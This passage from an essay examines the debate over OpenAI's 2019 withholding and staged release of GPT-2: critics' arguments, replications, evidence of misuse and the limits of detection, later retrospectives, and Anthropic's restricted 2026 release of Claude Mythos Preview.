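Withholding the model also made defence harder. Howard thought the only practical way to counter machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify it and push back, which would work better if many people had them. He also thought people couldn't make informed decisions about a technology they couldn't try. Vanya Cohen, who later built his own version of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

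Both releasing and withholding the model sounded "like bad outcomes" to Howard. Releasing it would bring misuse sooner, and withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

### Students, tinkerers and vetted researchers

According to VentureBeat, Anandkumar called OpenAI's approach counterproductive at TWIML's live panel in February. She said it hurt students and academic researchers in marginalised communities, who had the least access to computing resources, while doing little to stop malicious people from replicating the model. She argued that the blog post and the paper already gave such people enough information to reproduce it.

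Withholding GPT-2 might have hurt students even if the model was easy to reproduce, because the 100,000 dollars Howard estimated it would take is little to a government and far too much for most students. Amazon did give startups up to that amount in computing credits, and Google lent its chips to qualifying research groups. Everyone else had only the small version, which they could use to study how such models work but not to learn what the full one would do.

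Askell and Brundage restated their doubts about how people would use the model but said OpenAI had considered giving access to vetted researchers or industry partners. Zelikman similarly proposed contracts that would let some non-profit institutions use the model for specific research.

Vetting would answer only part of Anandkumar's complaint, because an unknown student is less likely to be chosen than a famous laboratory, but it would be better than giving access only to journalists. The law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that closed publication "systematically advantages larger research institutions at the expense of smaller ones", and that sharing with trusted partners had reduced the problem. OpenAI began sharing the full model with such partners in May, and in August it published a legal agreement that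 other organisations could use for the same purpose.

Sam Bowman, who studied language processing at New York University, called OpenAI's approach "worst-of-both-worlds". OpenAI's post thanks him for comments on drafts. His phrase fits the arrangement in February, because capable groups had a paper to work from while researchers with less money couldn't examine the model that OpenAI was warning them about.

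Nick Cammarata, who studied how neural networks work internally at OpenAI and had also commented on drafts, said in a statement for Zelikman's essay that it made him sad to think of the "tinkerers" who could have built applications or startups on GPT-2. But he thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far, and said that people who at first favoured release tended to soften their views after considering the benefits and safety concerns more carefully. That isn't strong evidence that OpenAI was right, since he was describing his own experience of discussions in and around the company.

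In a later podcast interview with Weights & Biases, *Miles Brundage — Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage said there was some "Zero-Sumness" between avoiding harm, if GPT-2 turned out to be very dangerous, and letting other people verify OpenAI's claims. He said OpenAI had started from a default of openness, but it made sense to gather more information before doing something potentially irreversible.

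Crootof pointed out that a lab that applied this principle strictly would never publish anything, because nobody can take back a published model or foresee every misuse of it. Brundage also wanted governments to give academics more computing power, which would help Anandkumar's students whether or not labs released their models.

### Was it responsible disclosure?

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, and Howard saw some merit in the comparison with computer security. A zero-day is a security flaw that attackers can use before anyone has had time to prepare, and Howard wasn't sure he wanted AI researchers to think releasing one was acceptable.

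EFF thought the comparison to responsible disclosure of software flaws was useless. It argued that no vendor could fix society's vulnerability to fake news the way one can fix a software flaw, so the public had to learn about the problem and find ways to manage it. Responsible disclosure also always ends in publication within a reasonable time, whereas OpenAI had set no release date and had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. EFF added that waiting would never make the model safer, since powerful institutions would be reproducing it in the meantime.

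EFF was right about the vendor and the date, but went too far in saying no delay could reduce the risk. People can use a delay to prepare, and software that detects machine-written text would be something like a fix. Whether anyone could build it depended on what OpenAI shared.

This made the lack of a proper risk assessment more serious. EFF complained that OpenAI had described risks while preventing independent researchers from studying them. As a test, Monarch suggested training a program to distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing, which he thought OpenAI could do in a couple of days. If the program worked well, there would be less reason to withhold the model, and if it failed, OpenAI would have some evidence for its warning.

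OpenAI could also help outsiders run such tests without giving them the model. In May, it published text from all four sizes of GPT-2, with about 250,000 samples for each size and setting, along with a first analysis of how detectable they were. Releasing those samples in February would have answered much of the criticism.

Zhang had accepted that a particularly dangerous deceptive technology might justify a short delay between publishing a paper and releasing the code, so that nobody could exploit it before the public had caught up. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was such a case, he wanted it to commit to releasing the model on a specific date in the near future.

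Zelikman would have supported a delay of some months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would use it to deal with the implications. He also thought that promising to release the model once better laws were in place would sound like a threat. That is a reasonable objection to making release depend on legislation, but it is weaker against Zhang's proposal. OpenAI could have set a date and postponed it if it found evidence of serious harm. Without a date, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was temporarily delaying the release or had permanently changed how it published its work.

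EFF worried that OpenAI's decision could lead other companies to publish less. Those companies already had commercial reasons to keep their code and data private, but the expectation of openness put some pressure on them to publish anyway. If OpenAI made withholding research look acceptable, the field could come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants". Zhang had the same fear, and hoped that 2019 would not be the year machine learning went from an open system to a closed one.

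## What did later events show about each side's predictions?

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, nearly nine months after announcing it (Synced, 2019). By then several groups had rebuilt the model, and two students had put a copy online. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The critics seemed to have been right about nearly everything, though the lack of known misuse is weaker evidence for their view than it looks.

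### The staged release

OpenAI had no plan for further releases until May, when it announced a "staged release" of GPT-2. It would publish larger and larger versions of the model and study the effects of each one.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | Count OpenAI first gave | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% |
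| August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI said in May that the second version carried more risk than the first but substantially less than the full model, and that many groups could already train something as good. It said it also considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, the demand for good uses, and what signs of misuse it could see or infer. It gave no figures for any of these factors and said it was still uncertain about some of them.

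By the August release, OpenAI's monitoring had found no malicious use and several helpful uses, such as completing programmers' code, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). But OpenAI also wrote that new research on how convincing people found generated text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It had given four universities and research centres access to the full model. OpenAI came closest to giving the fixed date Zhang had asked for when it said it planned to release that model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August version changed its mind.

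OpenAI wrote in its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that it left gaps between releases to allow time to analyse risks and benefits. Other groups released larger language models between August and November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, saying it also wanted to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". It hoped, too, that publishing the full model would help researchers detect text the model had generated.

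### How soon did others rebuild it?

Lipton had forecast comparable models within a month or two, and Howard had expected withholding GPT-2 to gain at least a couple of months. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 since February. It didn't name the groups or say when they had finished, and explained that such conversations meant "talking candidly about proprietary systems". Lipton may well have been right about what other labs could do, but nobody outside those conversations can check. Also in August, the chipmaker Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2 had.

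Still, nobody had released a 1.5-billion-parameter version to the public when OpenAI published its August update. The software company Hugging Face had chosen to hold back a large model, as had the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built a fake-news generator called Grover to study detection. The startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator about as big as the GPT-2 model that was already public. OpenAI saw these decisions as evidence that labs could coordinate. They also fit what Zhang had predicted and feared, that other labs would share less if OpenAI did.

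Connor Leahy, a computer-science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly released a full-size version that summer. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he announced that he had trained the model and would release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had never worked with this type of network before. The project took him about 200 hours and cost him 600 to 800 euros, because Google lent him its specialised chips for free. When he told the staff of Google's research programme that he was short of computing power, they usually gave him more. By Howard's reasoning, withholding the weights should have kept out anyone without the money to train a model, but Google's help meant that Leahy didn't need that money.

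Leahy changed his mind within a week. *The hacker learns to trust* quotes his account of an hour-long conversation with Clark, Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, which he found helpful but unconvincing. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, persuaded him with an argument that barely depended on GPT-2: somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before that happened.

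Leahy's model also turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* he reported a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, where OpenAI's model scored 8.6 (lower is better), and he doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. Commenters called his decision symbolic, though he thought that others could save computing time by starting from his model and that its faults were easy to fix. His trouble reproducing GPT-2 is some evidence in OpenAI's favour. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could, but the paper left out training details, and he made mistakes of his own.

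Two master's students at Brown University succeeded in replicating GPT-2 in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that the pair had no previous experience with language models. They adapted Grover's code, changed few of its settings, and collected their own training text by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They valued the computing time, which Google had again provided, at about $50,000. The Grover team's decision to withhold its largest model did little to stop the students, because they needed Grover's code more than its weights.

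Gokaslan and colleagues argued that they might as well publish their model, since so many people could train a comparable one and large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Measured by when an ordinary person could download a comparable model, the delay was about six months from OpenAI's announcement, several times as long as Lipton predicted. OpenAI probably gained much less time against governments and large companies, which could train one privately.

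The cost soon stopped being much of an obstacle. Andrej Karpathy's figure for OpenAI's original training run assumes 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour:

$$32\times 168\times 8\approx 43{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison, Karpathy reported training a model that matched GPT-2's average score across 22 tests in about three hours, on one machine with eight GPUs. He put the cost at roughly $73, about 1/600 of the cost of training the original GPT-2.

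### Did anyone misuse it?

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

This finding is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February, because for most of that time nobody could download it. Only the two smallest versions were available until August, and the 774-million-parameter version and the Brown students' copy had been available for less than three months. Spammers who get good results also have no reason to reveal their methods.

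Nor could OpenAI reliably recognise GPT-2's writing when it came across it. It had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which sounds high. But suppose that machines write one in every 100 comments on a website, and that a detector judges 95% of human and machine comments correctly. Among 10,000 comments it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly accuse 495 people, so the share of its accusations that were correct would be

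$$\frac{95}{95+495}\approx 16\%$$

At 99.9% accuracy, the share would be about 91%. OpenAI had said in August that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful in practice. Monarch had proposed building a detector to test whether GPT-2 was safe to publish, and by that test OpenAI had been right to worry. OpenAI got this result in time to publish it with the full model.

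The lack of known misuse is still some evidence that GPT-2 was not a great help to propagandists. Anyone could use the smaller versions for months, and somebody would probably have noticed if they had made a large difference. The full model has been public since November 2019, and even commentators who sympathise with OpenAI's caution don't claim that it did much damage. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes this partly to the alternatives already available. Rao's 2019 view that the quality of the writing was rarely what held fake news back could also explain it.

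Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether one of the smaller public versions of GPT-2 could fool readers. They described the experiment in a Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing. Each of 500 people then read the two genuine paragraphs, followed by either one of the fakes or the rest of the real article. Between 58% and 72% of readers found the fakes credible, depending on the text, compared with 83% for the real story. About a quarter of those who read the real story said they would share it, and so did about the same proportion of those who read the least credible fake.

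One of the chosen fakes described Ted Lieu, a California congressman, as chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which doesn't exist. Readers weren't checking facts, which supports Zelikman's view that fake news needn't be consistent to work. But every reader began with two paragraphs of real Times reporting, and a person had rejected 17 of the 20 continuations. Kreps and McCain thought a real disinformation campaign would also have people write the openings and filter the results. They may be right, but the experiment had no group reading a fake written entirely by a person, so it couldn't show how much GPT-2 would add to what a propagandist could already do.

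For its November decision, OpenAI used another Cornell survey, which compared different sizes of GPT-2. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. This is reasonable, but the gain looks small only because OpenAI had already published the 774-million version. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, which was released in May.

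The Cornell work wasn't fully independent of OpenAI, either. The resulting journal article, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), discloses that OpenAI provided early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked at OpenAI. Kreps paid for the research herself.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. Like the Cornell experiment, this was a demonstration by academics, and OpenAI reported no cases of extremist groups doing the same.

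Clark had predicted in February 2019 that the technology would be usable for propaganda in one or two years. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, appeared in 2020, and Stanford HAI (2024) summarised a later study in which researchers tested it against real propaganda. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing an existing article's main point, had it write three articles on each topic, and measured how persuasive people found them. They concluded that foreign actors could use AI to generate persuasive propaganda. Clark's timing was therefore a fairly accurate forecast of what the models could do, although a survey experiment doesn't show that anyone's campaign succeeded.

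### Was OpenAI too cautious?

Clark became less confident in such forecasts. He left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and in 2024 he published a retrospective on the GPT-2 decision, *GPT-2 five years later* (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still thought well-founded predictions of harm would eventually come true, but he wrote that "we have a poor record" of judging when the harms will arrive, at what scale and how severely. He called this a big problem for anyone using such predictions to justify present policy. He had grown wary of proposals such as licences for AI developers, because he thought governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still stood by the 2019 announcement's recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

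OpenAI went further in March 2025, when it wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks, to arrive as a sudden jump. If that were true, the only way to prepare would be to practise on weaker systems by treating them as more dangerous than they seemed. OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example. It now expected gradual progress, in which a company learns to make the next system safe by releasing the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes an earlier wording that was harsher about the old approach, with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" where the current text has "outsized caution".

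Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which "foreshadowed" iterative deployment, and that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He worried that OpenAI was now setting up a burden of proof that required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before people could slow anything down.

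Brundage was right about what OpenAI did from May onwards, but his account fits the February announcement less well, because that announcement contained no plan to release larger versions. OpenAI's 2025 account is also partly right that GPT-2 was practice. Shevlane's interviewee Cameron called the decision partly symbolic, and Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. But practice is useful whether AI improves suddenly or gradually, and the 2019 announcement discussed fake news and spam without mentioning a sudden jump.

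thezvi accepted that the full model's release had led to "nothing", but argued that this was obvious only in hindsight. He agreed that companies can learn by releasing models, provided they can switch them off if something goes wrong. Critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish the weights, and it could never have taken those back.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The argument started again in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. Clark and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, three of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement, had since co-founded Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations to find and fix security flaws in their software. It planned to make models of this class widely available once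 it had better safeguards. In June it released one publicly, with restrictions on its use.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote that the people behind GPT-2 had been using the same "scare, hype, release" trick for seven years. He is right about the sequence and the people. But a company that sincerely thought its model was dangerous, and then built safeguards for it, would follow the same steps, so the sequence alone can't show that the warning was insincere.

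The Decoder repeats the old claim that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but points to a real difference between the evidence of danger for GPT-2 and for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. OpenAI had published nothing comparable about GPT-2. Anthropic's approach was also much closer to responsible disclosure in the original sense. EFF had objected in 2019 that no vendor could fix society's vulnerability to fake news. Vendors can fix flaws in their operating systems, and several of them got Mythos Preview first in April.
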